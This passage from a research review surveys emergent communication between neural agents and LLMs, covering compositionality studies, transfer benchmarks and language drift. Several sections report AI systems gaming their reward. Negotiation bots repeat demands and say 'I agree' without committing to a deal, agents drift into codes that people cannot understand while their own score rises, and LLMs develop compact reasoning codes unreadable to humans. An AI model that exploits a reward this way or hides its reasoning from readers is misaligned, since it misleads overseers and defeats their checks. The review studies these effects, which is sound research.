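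Two years after the diagnosis, Galke and Raviv (2024), in *Learning and communication pressures in neural networks*, judged that researchers had resolved most of the mismatches. They credit length penalties, periodic resets and populations of varied agents. Larger populations, they add, also developed more systematic codes if each agent used the same network to speak and to understand. They also cite a re-analysis by Conklin and Smith, who attribute the failure to find a link between compositionality and generalization to the use of topographic similarity as a measure. However, the obvious kinds of variation do not explain every code that generalized well.

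"Resolved" overstates what the resets achieved. Raviv and colleagues' groups developed compositional languages in a single session of about five hours, with the same members throughout. A reset may imitate the arrival of a new generation, but that can't be what produced structure in those groups. Researchers also knew the human result before they chose each remedy. When a remedy works, it shows that a certain pressure is enough to produce the pattern in networks, but people may show the same pattern for another reason.

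### Learning a structured language

Researchers can compare how networks and people learn by teaching both the same languages, without first getting the networks to invent any. Galke, Ram and Raviv (2024), in *Deep neural networks and humans both benefit from compositional language structure*, used ten languages that groups of people had invented in an earlier experiment. The same shape moving in two directions might be called *kuim* and *goom* in the least structured languages, and *fest-ii* and *fest-ui* in the most structured ones.

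The researchers compared three kinds of learner: adults, the LLM GPT-3.5 and small recurrent networks. The adults had already learned the languages in a previous study. GPT-3.5 received the labels and their meanings in its prompt and had to complete the label for another scene. The 1,000 networks, 100 for each language, started with no language and went through the same kinds of lesson as the adults, in the same order.

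All three kinds of learner labeled new scenes more systematically when the language had more structure. The networks' labels for new scenes were also closer to the ones people produced, and the recurrent networks' labels were more similar to each other. Structure helped them memorize familiar labels too, though this advantage shrank with practice while the advantage for new scenes grew. By round 60 of 100, the networks reproduced the familiar labels of every language with a similarity of at least 0.8 out of 1.

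Structured languages do better on new scenes partly because of how the score works. It measures whether scenes with similar meanings get similar labels, and a learner of an irregular language has no regular pattern to extend. The memorization results don't have this problem, because each scene has a correct label. They support the earlier finding that structure helps new neural agents learn a language, even if the agents that invent one can do without it.

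### Word order and case marking

A sentence about a dog biting a cat has to make clear which animal did the biting. English does this with word order, while Russian uses case endings. *Sobaka ukusila koshku* and *koshku ukusila sobaka* both mean that the dog bit the cat, because the *-u* in *koshku* marks the cat as the one bitten. Using both methods would be redundant, and languages with flexible word order tend to have case markers, while those with fixed order often have few or none.

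This trade-off has been hard to reproduce in simulations. *The Effect of Efficient Messaging and Input Variability* (2021) describes an earlier experiment by Chaabouni and colleagues in which a chain of neural agents learned and passed on a ready-made language for giving directions in a grid, but the trade-off did not clearly appear.

Lian, Bisazza and Verhoef (2023), in *Communication Drives the Emergence of Language Universals in Neural Agents*, added communication. Their speaking and listening agents first learned a miniature language from examples. Reinforcement learning then rewarded them for understanding each other. The design closely followed earlier experiments with people, and the agents reproduced the human trade-off although the networks had no specific built-in preference for it. This is stronger evidence than a match produced by penalizing redundancy directly. It also suggests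 that some failures to match people come from leaving out communication rather than from the networks themselves.

Both this study and the one on structured languages start from an existing language, which groups of people had invented in one case and the researchers supplied in the other. Bailey and colleagues therefore distinguish such work from emergent language. Both studies show how networks learn a language, and the one with the supplied language also shows how networks change it through use. Neither shows that networks would invent a language with the same features.

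### Pairs of people, pairs of LLMs and mixed pairs

In *Shaping Shared Languages*, Kouwenhoven and colleagues had 15 pairs of people, 15 pairs of LLMs (Llama 3 70B) and 15 pairs of one person and one LLM play the same game. It used 27 items, one for each combination of three shapes, three colors and three numbers. Every player began with random labels, such as *watopo*, for 15 of the items. Partners then took turns describing an item for the other to pick out from four, and at the end each player labeled all 27.

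People found the original labels hard to learn. After two rounds of study, they matched labels to items correctly 47 percent of the time and typed the right label only 10 percent. They soon replaced most of the labels with their own, and their success rose from 52 percent in the first round to 80 percent in the fourth. Some showed number by repetition, as in *pufepufe* for two green shapes. This works for up to three shapes but would soon become impractical for larger numbers.

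The LLMs matched 97 percent of the labels correctly, which is unsurprising because the answers were in their prompts. They coordinated well from the first round but did not improve. Their final languages were also less expressive than the people's. On average, 62 percent of the LLMs' labels were unique (about 17 different labels for the 27 items), compared with 84 percent of the people's (about 23). The LLMs' labels were longer and their word order was more fixed, while people varied both the order and the symbols they used for the same thing.

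People also reused labels in the first chain experiment, where nothing discouraged it. Here the partners had to understand each other, which usually stops people from reusing labels. Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest that the instruction to communicate successfully may have been too weak for the LLMs, or that the LLMs could often identify an item from a vague label because the other three candidates were different enough.

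Mixed pairs succeeded 66 percent of the time, less often than the other two kinds of pair but well above the 25 percent expected from guessing. Their languages were closer to those of people in number of different labels, label length and freedom of word order. However, they had less structure, as measured by topographic similarity, than the languages of LLM pairs. More structure was associated with better communication in all three kinds of pair.

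Kouwenhoven and colleagues conclude that the LLM was the more flexible partner. One partner was a person, so some movement towards human habits was inevitable, but the languages ended up more like the human ones than like the LLMs'. This is encouraging for anyone who wants people and machines to develop shared terms, at least for simple items. The researchers had told the 15 people that their partner was human, so the fact that nine believed it is weak evidence that the LLM behaved like a person.

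The two kinds of player faced slightly different tasks. People saw pictures and had to remember the labels. The LLM received each item as a list with separate entries for shape, color and number, so it didn't have to find the attributes itself, and its prompt contained the whole vocabulary.

### Prior language and different ways of learning

All the human participants already spoke a language. A Dutch speaker who can't use Dutch words still knows that a message can have parts and that a part can keep its meaning across messages. Kirby and colleagues reply that if people had just imposed their own language on the labels, the two chain experiments would not have produced such different results. This is a good answer to the claim that prior language explains everything, but people may still have found the compositional solution because they already knew a compositional language, and used that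 solution only when ambiguous labels stopped working.

This makes it harder to tell what neural agents lack. In most emergent-language experiments, the agents differ from people in memory and in how they take part in conversation, and they have also never learned a language. Any of these differences could explain why people develop structure more readily. Researchers can't run the obvious control, a group of adults who have never learned a language. They can vary a network's previous training, but comparing LLMs with small agents doesn't isolate the effect of knowing a language, because the two differ in so many other ways.

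Networks can also match people's results by a different process. People may learn a structured language well because they work out a few rules instead of memorizing every label. Networks may learn it well because reused parts appear more often in training, a possibility Galke and colleagues describe. In a fully compositional language for Kirby and colleagues' 27 pictures, the part that means "blue" occurs in nine labels, so a network has nine chances to learn it in one pass through the language, whereas a holistic label occurs only once. Both processes make structured languages easier to learn, so that result alone is not enough to distinguish them. Tests that change the conditions are more informative. For example, larger groups strain human memory, but adding identical agents to a population had little effect on the structure of their code.

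## Tests of whether an invented language helps a model learn a human one

A neural network that has learned one human language learns a related one more easily. Papadimitriou and Jurafsky (2020) found in *Learning Music Helps You Read* that networks trained first on Portuguese predicted Spanish much better than networks trained first on Turkish, even though the experiment gave the languages no words in common. If emergent languages share structure with human ones, a model trained first on agents' messages should need less human text afterwards. Unlike the measures of compositionality, this test requires no list of attributes.

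The same experiments test the practical hope that agents could supply training text without people. Boldt and Mortensen (2024), in *XferBench*, object that text collected from the web is full of bias, toxic language and possible violations of intellectual property. Most languages also have very little text. Li, Ponti and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Communication Pretraining for Few-Shot Machine Translation*, point out that Wikipedia covers 278 of roughly 7,100 spoken languages. Trained agents can produce as many messages as needed, and Boldt and Mortensen listed such data among the field's engineering goals in 2022.

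### From a set of messages to a score

XferBench is a standard version of the test, which goes as follows:

1. Two agents play a game until they have a working code. The sender then describes many inputs, and its messages form the corpus.
2. A new language model with 65 million parameters trains on 15 million symbols from the corpus by predicting each next symbol. The program repeats the corpus if it is too short.
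3. The program resets the layers that handle particular symbols, because "symbol 7" corresponds to no human word, and keeps the other weights.
4. The model trains on 2 million tokens of Wikipedia text in one human language.
5. The program measures the model's cross-entropy on other text in that language.

XferBench carries out the last two steps separately for ten languages, including Basque, Japanese and Urdu, and averages the results. Cross-entropy is the loss that LLMs are trained to minimize. Here it is averaged over the tokens of the test text, and a lower value means better predictions. Some studies instead report perplexity, which is e to the power of the cross-entropy. A perplexity of 200 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 200 equally likely tokens. XferBench scores run from about 5.2 to 5.5, which correspond to perplexities of about 180 to 240.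 A difference of 0.1 in the score changes perplexity by about 10 percent.

### Translation from a few hundred examples

Li and colleagues tried an earlier form of transfer that reused the agents themselves. They trained two sender-receiver pairs on photographs until each receiver could pick the right photograph out of 128 more than 99 percent of the time. To build a translation program, they joined the receiver from one pair, which reads messages, to the sender from the other, which writes them. They put a small network called an adapter between the two and trained the combined model on translated sentences. A penalty that faded during training kept the weights close to the values learned in the game.

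These are the scores for English to German on the BLEU scale, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures overlap with a human translation:

| Model | 500 sentence pairs | 10,000 sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Random starting weights | 4.3 | 15.2 |
| Random starting weights, adapter | 5.2 | 16.9 |
| Weights from the game | 6.5 | 16.3 |
| Weights from the game, adapter | 7.5 | 17.6 |
| Weights from the game, adapter, penalty | 8.4 | 21.6 |

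With 500 examples, the full method nearly doubled the score, though a score of 8 still means a very poor translation. With 10,000 examples, the weights from the game added only 0.7 points to a model that already had the adapter. The penalty added another 4 points, but Li and colleagues did not try a similar penalty on a model with random starting weights. Some of the gain may therefore come from limiting how far the weights can move, which discourages memorization, rather than from what the agents learned about communicating.

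It is also unclear what the agents passed on. The gains were no larger for translating captions than for translating proceedings of the European Parliament, even though the agents had practiced on photographs.

### Transferring only the messages

Yao, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Linking Emergent and Natural Languages via Corpus Transfer*, trained a new model on messages in an invented language, separate from the agents that invented it. The messages described photographs in up to 15 symbols, and the model then learned from 2 million tokens of human text. Training first on 2 million tokens of the invented language reduced perplexity by an average of 24.6 percent across ten human languages, compared with no earlier training.

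With a first corpus of 2 million tokens, the emergent language helped more than Spanish Wikipedia. That advantage disappeared when the corpus grew to 30 million tokens, which reduced perplexity by a further 23.8 percent with Spanish but only 2.4 percent with the emergent language. Yao and colleagues suggest that the emergent messages were simple and repetitive, so the model learned from them quickly but gained little from seeing more.

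They then altered the messages to see where the benefit came from. The table gives perplexities after training on 15 million tokens of each kind:

| Earlier training | Romanian | Hebrew |
|---|---|---|
| None | 265 | 446 |
| Emergent messages | 198 | 375 |
| The same messages with their symbols shuffled | 211 | 383 |
| Messages from an untrained sender | 313 | 575 |

Training on messages from an untrained sender did harm, so earlier training does not always help. But the shuffled messages kept about 80 percent of the gain for Romanian and almost 90 percent for Hebrew. Most of the benefit therefore cannot have come from the order of the symbols within a message, or from anything like English word order. A model might instead have learned that some symbols tend to occur in the same message, as "airplane" and "runway" tend to occur in the same sentence.

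Topographic similarity did not predict which languages would help. Across 200 languages saved at different stages of training, its correlation with performance was 0.03 for Romanian and 0.003 for Hebrew. The agents' success on new images correlated much more strongly, at 0.67 and 0.74. The best predictor was how well a translation program could turn messages into English captions for the same images, with correlations of 0.76 and 0.83.

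A perfectly compositional code can be useless for helping a model learn a human language. Suppose one symbol gives an object's color and the next its shape, and the game combines colors and shapes at random. The color gives no clue to the shape, so the corpus looks like a random string to a model trained only on the messages. Boldt and Mortensen make the same point, and in their experiments training first on random strings gave worse results than no earlier training. Compositionality is a relation between messages and meanings, and the corpus contains no meanings. A transfer score, whether high or low, is therefore weak evidence about whether a language is compositional.

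Yao and colleagues tested meaning in a second task. A model learned to produce the emergent message for a photograph, then learned to write English captions. With 5,000 captioned photographs, the earlier training on emergent messages raised its score on a standard measure of caption quality from 30.8 to 35.7, while earlier training on English captions raised it to 48.0. With the full set of about 500,000 captions, the scores were 117.5 without earlier training, 118.1 with emergent messages and 118.5 with English.

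### How emergent languages rank

Boldt and Mortensen ran XferBench on seven human languages, six emergent ones and two artificial languages made of nested brackets. Human languages gave the best results. Most of the emergent languages did about as well as the brackets, and all of them did better than no earlier training. One emergent language did clearly better than the others but worse than every human language. It came from a plain referential game about lists of 12 attributes, with messages of up to 31 symbols. Languages from games with photographs of birds or other realistic images did no better than one from a toy game with a vocabulary of six.

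To check that the score predicts something useful, the researchers also trained models to translate English into French. They tried three ways of training: adjusting all the weights, doing so with less data and smaller steps, and adjusting only the layers that handle particular words. These are the results on a 100-point scale of overlap with human translations:

| Earlier training | All weights | Less data, smaller steps | Word layers only |
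|---|---|---|---|
| Seven human languages | 47.5–48.0 | 31.7–37.2 | 22.2–31.4 |
| Two bracket languages | 47.5–48.2 | 34.3–35.0 | 10.5–12.0 |
| Best emergent language | 47.7 | 30.7 | 24.7 |
| Five other emergent languages | 3.3–47.6 | 17.3–25.6 | 16.2–21.6 |
| None | 11.4 | 28.1 | 4.3 |

XferBench scores correlated strongly with these results (between −0.75 and −0.84, negative because a lower XferBench score is better). But how the emergent languages ranked against the bracket languages depended on the training method. When most of the network was frozen, every emergent language was more useful than the bracket languages. With less data and smaller training steps, the bracket languages matched human languages, while five of the six emergent languages were worse than no earlier training. Claims that one artificial language is "closer" to human language than another are hard to defend if the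 ranking changes with the training method.

### The search for the most human-like language

Low scores might simply reflect badly chosen games. *Searching for the Most Human-like Emergent Language* therefore used XferBench to look for better settings for an ordinary referential game. The researchers varied ten settings, such as vocabulary size, message length, number of attributes and learning rate. Testing every combination of just three values per setting would take 59,049 runs, or almost seven years of computing at an hour per run.

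They used a method that concentrates on promising settings. It divides the combinations tried so far into a good group and a bad group, then estimates how likely any new combination x is to belong with each. The next run uses a combination for which this ratio is high:

p(x | good) / p(x | bad)

The main search consisted of 1,171 runs in four rounds. After each round, the researchers narrowed or moved the search ranges. They scored the invented languages on Danish alone and ran the ten-language test only on the best ones. The Danish score accounts for more than 95 percent of the variation in the full score.

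The most useful vocabularies had between 1,000 and 10,000 symbols. Typically, the sender could choose from about 10,000 and used about 1,000. Most experiments use far fewer. Of eight emergent-language systems in an earlier collection, only one produced more than 70 different symbols. In the best run, objects had 11 attributes with six values each, which gives about 363 million combinations, so even 10,000 symbols is a small vocabulary by comparison. Longer messages, larger networks and longer training also helped.

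The three best emergent languages beat all the others in the comparison and the Hindi corpus, but remained well behind Mandarin, French and Arabic. Hindi was an outlier, probably because of how the tokenizer divided the text. The same text took 2.1 million tokens in Hindi, 900,000 in French and 470,000 in Mandarin. XferBench fixes the number of tokens, so the model trained on much less Hindi text. When the researchers changed the tokenization method, French and Mandarin fell to about Hindi's level. The three emergent languages improved on earlier ones, but beating Hindi in this test doesn't mean that agents had matched a human language.

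Much of the difference between languages was associated with entropy, a measure here of how varied the individual symbols are. Hindi had about 7 bits, equivalent to 128 equally common tokens, while human languages in this test usually have about 11 bits, equivalent to 2,048. In 411 runs with randomly chosen settings, entropy had a correlation of −0.57 with the XferBench score, on which lower is better, so more varied languages usually helped more. Languages with low entropy never did well, but high entropy did not guarantee a good score. When the researchers optimized entropy directly, the languages were clearly worse than those from the main search.

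### Music, code and brackets

The inference from transfer to human likeness has a more basic problem, because data that nobody would call a language also helps. Papadimitriou and Jurafsky trained recurrent networks on various sequences, froze most of the weights and adjusted only the word layers to Spanish. These were the perplexities on new Spanish text:

| Earlier training | Perplexity on Spanish |
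|---|---|
| Random words with Spanish frequencies | 493 |
| Piano music | 256 |
| Nested brackets | 171 |
| Flat pairs | 170 |
| Java code, without comments | 139 |
| Eleven other human languages | 61–118 |
| Spanish | 52 |

Each pair of "brackets" was a number that appeared once to open the pair and again to close it. In the nested version, the program always closed the most recently opened pair first, as in 5 9 9 5. In the flat version, pairs could cross, as in 5 9 5 9. Nesting made no difference, although it is often considered the central feature of human grammar. Papadimitriou and Jurafsky suggest that a network may benefit just as much from learning to look back for one related item, as a reader does when matching a verb to its subject.

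Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025), in *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, found a similar effect with transformers, the type of network used in LLMs. They trained a model with a billion parameters first on about 30 million tokens of brackets whose pairs could cross, then on English. It needed 1.10 billion tokens in total, 33 percent fewer than the 1.63 billion that a model trained only on English needed to reach the same loss.

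They also tested whether simple statistics could explain the gain. They generated imitations that matched the bracket language's frequencies of single symbols, pairs or triples but did not follow its rule. All the imitations worked less well than the real brackets, and those that matched only single symbols were the worst. After learning English, the model still relied on parts of the network that it had developed for the brackets. The benefit therefore seems to come from learning to track relations across a sequence, which are found in human language but are far from unique to it.

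Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, used data further removed from language, taken from grids of cells that changed step by step according to randomly generated rules. Training on 164 million tokens of this data improved later language modeling by up to 6 percent. The grids involve no sender, receiver or meaning, so this kind of transfer does not require communication. *Listen and Chant Before You Read* (2026) reports a similar benefit from music and attributes it to a network's ability to follow patterns over long distances.

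A good XferBench score is evidence that an emergent language has some useful sequential structure. The language would have to do reliably better than these alternatives to show that it resembles human language in particular. Yao and colleagues' messages matched or beat brackets with Spanish word frequencies in most of their comparisons, which is encouraging because nobody had programmed any structure into the messages, but the mixed translation results make the advantage look less secure.

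### Whether the entropy pattern sets emergent languages apart

In the 2025 search, researchers compared entropy and transfer scores for emergent languages, human languages and four kinds of language generated by a script, including two kinds of brackets. Emergent and human languages mostly had close to the lowest entropy found among languages with equally good transfer scores. The scripted languages often had much more entropy than their scores seemed to require, even when the scores were good. The researchers concluded that emergent languages are more than scripted languages "with extra steps". The emergent languages' relatively low entropy would fit the tendency of agents to make few distinctions beyond those a game requires. Nobody had rewarded the agents for low entropy or transfer.

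The comparison is somewhat uneven. Some of the emergent languages came from a search that selected for good transfer scores, whereas the researchers varied the settings of the scripted languages one at a time. The entropy measure also ignores word order, and in a scripted language it depends largely on the vocabulary and word frequencies the programmer chooses, so adjusting these could probably move a bracket language closer to the frontier. The pattern suggests that communication produces economical codes without anyone designing them to be economical, but a code can be economical without having anything like human grammar.

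### When human text is plentiful

A 24.6 percent reduction in perplexity after 2 million tokens is weak evidence about LLMs, which learn from trillions. Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, examined what happens with more text. They used brackets, cellular automata and other non-linguistic data but no emergent languages, so their results apply to emergent languages only by analogy.

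When all models had the same total amount of computation, starting with artificial data never gave a lower loss than using human text throughout. This was true even with only 100 million tokens of human text, because repeating that text was a better use of computation than training on any of the artificial data. The result was the same for a model with 881 million parameters trained on 50 billion tokens.

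Artificial data did help when models trained on it in addition to the usual amount of training. The gains appeared with 50 and 100 million tokens of human text but not with 1 billion. Models also lost what they had learned from the artificial data once they began training on human text. Mixing the two kinds of data prevented this loss but did not significantly improve the models' language.

Some earlier gains depended on the models' random starting weights. Stern and colleagues reproduced a 5.4 percent improvement from cellular automata, then chose smaller starting values for the word layer. This change helped the model without artificial data more than the model with it, and the gap between them closed. Emergent-language experiments could have the same weakness. Yao and colleagues tuned the learning rate of their comparison model but do not report trying different starting weights.

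This leaves languages with very little text as the most plausible use. Even then, someone building a model for Kazakh can train it first on Spanish or English, which have plenty of text, and human languages were the better preparation in nearly every comparison with larger corpora. Training first on an invented language would also only partly avoid biased or copyrighted text, because the invented symbols do not carry over and the model still has to learn every word from human text.

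The results at 50 and 100 million tokens matter more to science, because a child hears a comparable amount of language. They suggest that some general training on structured sequences first can help a network learn from that amount of text. Researchers have yet to test whether emergent languages would help more than brackets at that scale.

Communication games may be more useful for a model already trained on human languages. Downey, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to translate by learning to communicate*, used them to fine-tune a large multilingual model instead of training a new one on invented messages. This produced better translations in all four languages they studied than a standard method that also uses no translated examples.

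## Agents that start from human language

Agents that already speak English can win a referential game without inventing a language. But if researchers reward them only for winning, their English moves away from human usage, sometimes so far that people can't understand it. Researchers call this language drift.

A sender and a receiver can drift away from English even if both have first learned to match English captions to pictures. For example, the sender might see a tent and, because it draws its words partly at random, write "tree tree". The receiver has to guess between two pictures and happens to pick the tent. REINFORCE then makes the sender more likely to write "tree tree" for tents, and the receiver more likely to pick the tent when it reads "tree tree". As in Lewis's game, many codes earn the full reward. "Tree tree" earns as much as "tent", so nothing in the training pushes the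 pair back towards English.

A person in the receiver's place would keep choosing the tree, so the sender would lose its reward. This kind of drift therefore depends on a partner that adapts to the sender's mistakes.

### Facebook's negotiating bots

The most famous case of drift led to news reports in 2017 claiming that Facebook had shut down an AI in a panic because it had invented a secret language. In the study behind the reports, *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) tried to build a program that could bargain with people in English. They collected 5,808 negotiations in which two people divided a few books, hats and balls. Each item had a different value for each person, neither could see the other's values, and both got nothing if they failed to agree.

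A recurrent network first learned to imitate these conversations. It wrote fluent English but gave in too easily, so the researchers had it practice against a copy of itself, with its share of the items as the reward. When they updated both copies, the language diverged from English. They mention this divergence in one sentence, as their reason for freezing one copy and training only the other. They also gave the learner one update on human conversations after every four updates from the game.

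SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Did Not Invent a Secret Language* (2026) describes the drifting messages as repetitive strings that scored well in the negotiation. The researchers wanted a program that could talk to people, so they changed the training. One of them, Dhruv Batra, spent considerable effort correcting the press reports.

The remedy kept the language close to English. Most of the new sentences that the imitation model produced were fluent, and practice made the negotiator only slightly worse at predicting what people would write, raising its perplexity from 5.47 to 5.86. But the negotiator was less successful with people. The table gives average scores out of 10, counting failed negotiations as zero. "Planning" means that the program simulated several endings of the conversation for each possible reply and chose the reply with the best average result.

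| Program | Score against the imitation model | Score against people | Negotiations with people that ended in a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4 | 4.7 | 77% |
| Practice for reward | 7.1 | 4.3 | 67% |
| Planning | 7.3 | 5.2 | 72% |
| Practice and planning | 8.3 | 4.6 | 57% |

Practice raised the program's score against the frozen partner by 1.7 points but lowered it slightly against people. The program had learned to repeat the same demand in different words. This worked on the frozen partner, which tended to give in, but people often preferred to walk away with nothing. When the program did reach a deal with a person, it scored 6.4 points, compared with 6.2 for the imitation model.

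The program that combined practice and planning also often opened a message with "I agree" or "Deal" and then made a counteroffer. The messages were good English, but these words no longer committed the program to a deal. Lewis and colleagues suggest that it had picked up a pattern from the human conversations, where such words usually came just before the end and were rarely followed by more haggling.

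### Adding human language to the game

Freezing the partner is one way to limit drift. Another is to reward human usage directly, by training the sender on two losses at once:

L = λ_f L_game + λ_s L_human

L_game falls as the agents win more often, and L_human falls as the sender's words get closer to what people wrote for the same picture. The two weights λ determine how much each counts. Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni did this in their one-symbol image game by also training the sender to name objects with their human labels. Learning to call a dog "dog" in the naming task encourages the sender to use the same symbol for dogs in the game. The approach requires human labels, which the agents were originally meant to learn without.

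*Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (Lee, Cho and Kiela, 2019) treated translation as a game in which one agent turned French sentences into English and a second turned that English into German. The reward depended on the German, so the English was free to change. A penalty for improbable English kept the sentences grammatical, but they could still describe the wrong thing. The best results came from also tying the English to a picture of what the original sentence described.

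Lowe and colleagues reported in 2020 that agents did better when they learned from human data before playing with each other than when they invented a code before learning human language. This is evidence against having agents invent a language as a first step towards learning ours, at least in the two small games they tried.

### A captioning model steered by reward

*Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman, 2020) compared several of these methods and tested each sender with human receivers. The paper splits the task into knowing how to say something, which a model can learn from text, and knowing what to say, which it can learn from a game. In the game, the sender had to describe one picture so that the receiver could tell it from another. The pictures were cartoon scenes of two children, Mike and Jenny, with human-written captions.

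In the simplest combination, the sender first learned to write captions and then trained on the game's reward. Its messages soon degenerated into strings like "it is camping camping", with "camping" repeated many times. To prevent this, the researchers penalized the sender for moving away from its original captions. With such a penalty, training maximizes

E[R(m)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π₀ gives the probability of each message m before the game, π the probability now, and KL measures how far apart the two are. The best possible sender under this rule gives each message a probability proportional to π₀(m) · exp(R(m)/β). In this game a success earned 1 and a failure −1, so a message that always succeeds gains a factor of e^(2/β) over one that always fails. Suppose a nonsense string starts out a billion times less probable than an ordinary caption, but the string succeeds and the caption fails.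 With β at 1, the string gains a factor of about 7 and stays very rare. With β at 0.05, the factor is about 2 × 10¹⁷, and the nonsense wins. The penalty therefore slows drift or stops it depending on its size, and a large one also leaves the sender less room to learn the game.

The alternative was to leave the captioning model alone and learn only how to choose among its captions. The frozen model proposed 20 captions, and the sender picked one. In the version that worked best with people, the probability of choosing caption s was proportional to

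p(target | s, both pictures) × p(s | target)

The first factor is the sender's estimate of how likely a receiver is to pick the target after reading s, and the second is the probability the captioning model gives s for that picture. Suppose "Jenny is smiling" has a caption probability of 0.6 but is true of both pictures, so a receiver would be right half the time. The product is 0.30. A caption about the tent, with a probability of 0.4 and a 90 percent chance of being understood, scores 0.36, so the sender is more likely to choose it.

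These are the success rates for pairs of similar pictures, where guessing gives 50 percent:

| Sender | With the receiver from its training | With people |
|---|---|---|
| Game reward only, no human language | 98% | 50% |
| Captions only | 77% | 78% |
| Captions, then reward | 82% | 62% |
| Captions, then reward with a penalty | 79% | 69% |
| Captions and reward together | 94% | 71% |
| Frozen captions, chosen by reward | 92% | 81% |
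| Frozen captions, chosen by predicted understanding | 83% | 86% |

The code that agents invented from scratch worked best between agents but was useless to people. In all three cases where the reward could change the captioning model, people understood the sender less well than they understood plain captions. Only the last method, choosing among samples, was significantly better than captions alone. Lazaridou and colleagues point out that it works only if the samples already include a suitable sentence, which is much less likely with a general language model than with one that describes a particular picture.

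### Drift in what sentences imply

Lazaridou and colleagues distinguish three kinds of drift, including structural and semantic drift. In structural drift, messages stop being grammatical, as with "camping camping". In semantic drift, messages stay grammatical but words change their meaning. For example, one of their senders used "tree" for the ground. A program can detect structural drift by checking how probable a message is under an ordinary language model, and semantic drift by checking how probable the message is as a description of the picture.

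They called the third kind pragmatic drift, in which a message is fluent and true but the receiver takes it to imply something a person would not. To isolate it, the researchers had the sender choose only among captions that people had written for the target picture, so every message was correct English. In one case the sender chose "Mike has a hat". Mike had a hat in both pictures, so a human receiver could only guess, but the artificial receiver chose correctly. The two agents had apparently come to use the sentence to signal some other difference between the pictures, perhaps the color of the hat or the brightness of the image.

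The more of the two networks the reward could change, the further they moved from people:

| What the game's reward could change | Success with the trained receiver | Success with people |
|---|---|---|
| Only the choice of caption | 88% | 92% |
| Also the sender's vision | 92% | 90% |
| Also both agents' vision | 96% | 88% |

Success with people falls by only four points, but the agents' own score rises at the same time, so anyone watching only that score would think communication was improving. The researchers found the problem by asking people. They partly fixed it by training a receiver in advance on well-chosen human captions and then freezing it, much as Lewis and colleagues had frozen the second negotiator. With this receiver, success with people rose from 69 to 75 percent for the sender with the penalty, but fell from 71 to 68 percent for the sender that learned captions and the game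 together.

### Reasoning text

A similar thing happens when a model generates text mainly for its own use. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model from 2025, learned by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, without first training on examples of well-written reasoning. Its reasoning text came to mix languages. For the next model, DeepSeek-R1, the developers added a reward for keeping to one language and found that this slightly reduced performance.

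The cause resembles that of drift in a game. The reward depends on the answer, and only the model itself has to be able to use the intermediate text. The result was far milder than "camping camping", though, because words in a mixture of Chinese and English keep their usual meanings and a bilingual reader can follow them. The small loss in performance suggests that the most effective reasoning is not quite the same as readable reasoning, but it doesn't mean that the model had started to reason in its own code.

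Some researchers now pursue such codes on purpose. *When LLMs Develop Languages* presents a method in which several LLMs invent compact systems of symbols for reasoning. The method tests the systems and keeps those that lead to correct answers with fewer tokens. Human-like language is not a goal, and a language that people could read would use more tokens.

### LLMs in signaling games

LLMs can also play the older games with made-up symbols, without any change to their weights, by reading a record of earlier rounds in their prompts. In 2024, Kouwenhoven and colleagues had copies of one LLM learn an artificial language, use it in a referential game and pass it on to new copies. The languages started out holistic and acquired some compositional structure, and passing them on made them easier to learn. But many objects could also end up with the same label, as in Kirby and colleagues' first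 chains of human learners.

What an agent can remember makes a large difference. Talebirad, Redman and colleagues (2026), in *From Signals to Structure*, had two copies of a small commercial model, gpt-5.4-mini, play 200 rounds with eight objects that differed in color, shape and size. The sender's messages were three symbols long, with three symbols to choose from, and the receiver picked from four objects. All the agents could see the last 20 rounds, and some had additional memory. These are averages over three runs for the last 50 rounds:

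| Additional memory | Success | Topographic similarity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 0.35 |
| Private notebook, rewritten every round | 65% | 0.00 |
| Private list of ten entries | 53% | 0.18 |
| The same list and a general note | 46% | 0.12 |
| Public table of successful messages | 83% | 0.00 |

The public table did best because the program compiled it for both agents, who only had to look up the answer. The private lists did worse as old and contradictory entries piled up. The general note was meant to hold insights such as "the first symbol gives the color", but by round 30 it had usually stopped changing and held only reminders of what was already in the prompt. Agents with no additional memory had the most structured codes, yet 75 percent of their objects shared a message with another object. The receiver could often still identify the right object because it saw only four candidates.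 The spread between runs was large, so the smaller differences mean little.

When Talebirad and colleagues varied the number of possible messages, agents with a notebook did better with more messages, reaching 87 percent success with 25, while agents without one did best with a moderate number. The least reliable setting had exactly as many messages as objects. According to one theoretical argument, this setting should produce the most structure, because no message can go unused. But with eight objects and eight messages, a perfect code has to use every message once, and only 48 of the 40,320 ways of doing so give each attribute its own position. A pair of agents that makes a bad choice early has no spare message to correct it with.

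These agents had more help than the small networks in earlier research. Their prompts named the objects in English, as in "red_circle_small", and told the sender to use the same code for the same object and different codes for different ones. Untrained networks have to discover that rule from reward. The LLMs still often ended up with something close to a lookup table, so knowing a compositional language is evidently not enough to make a model build one.

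### Two different models that share a code

Two copies of one model might communicate successfully because they share the same associations. To rule this out, *Communication between Frozen Large Language Models via Prompt Optimization* (Anand, Chandrasekaran and Chaitanya, 2026) used models from two different providers. Each object was a string of four arbitrary letters with eight possible values each, giving 4,096 objects. Each message was a string of 12 symbols from a two-symbol alphabet. After each round, the only feedback to both agents was whether the receiver had picked the right object out of eight. A separate program used each agent's record to rewrite its prompt, and the models' weights never changed.

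A code that gives each letter its own block of three symbols fits this channel exactly. In one run, the object *zjvx* became *ggm mgm gmm mmm*, with *ggm* for *z* and *mgm* for *j*. The receiver can therefore learn the blocks for up to four letters from one successful round, whereas with a holistic code it would learn only one of 4,096 messages. Although the agents saw only 19 past rounds at a time, their code worked for objects they had never seen. In successful pairs, it still worked when the researchers removed the record of past rounds, because the rules were now in the prompts.

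The second game left no room for separate blocks. Its 216 objects had three letters with six values each. Three separate blocks would need nine symbols, and messages had only eight. But eight binary symbols allow 256 messages, which is enough if the sender treats the whole object as a number in base six. With letter values a, b and c from 0 to 5, it can compute

n = 36a + 6b + c

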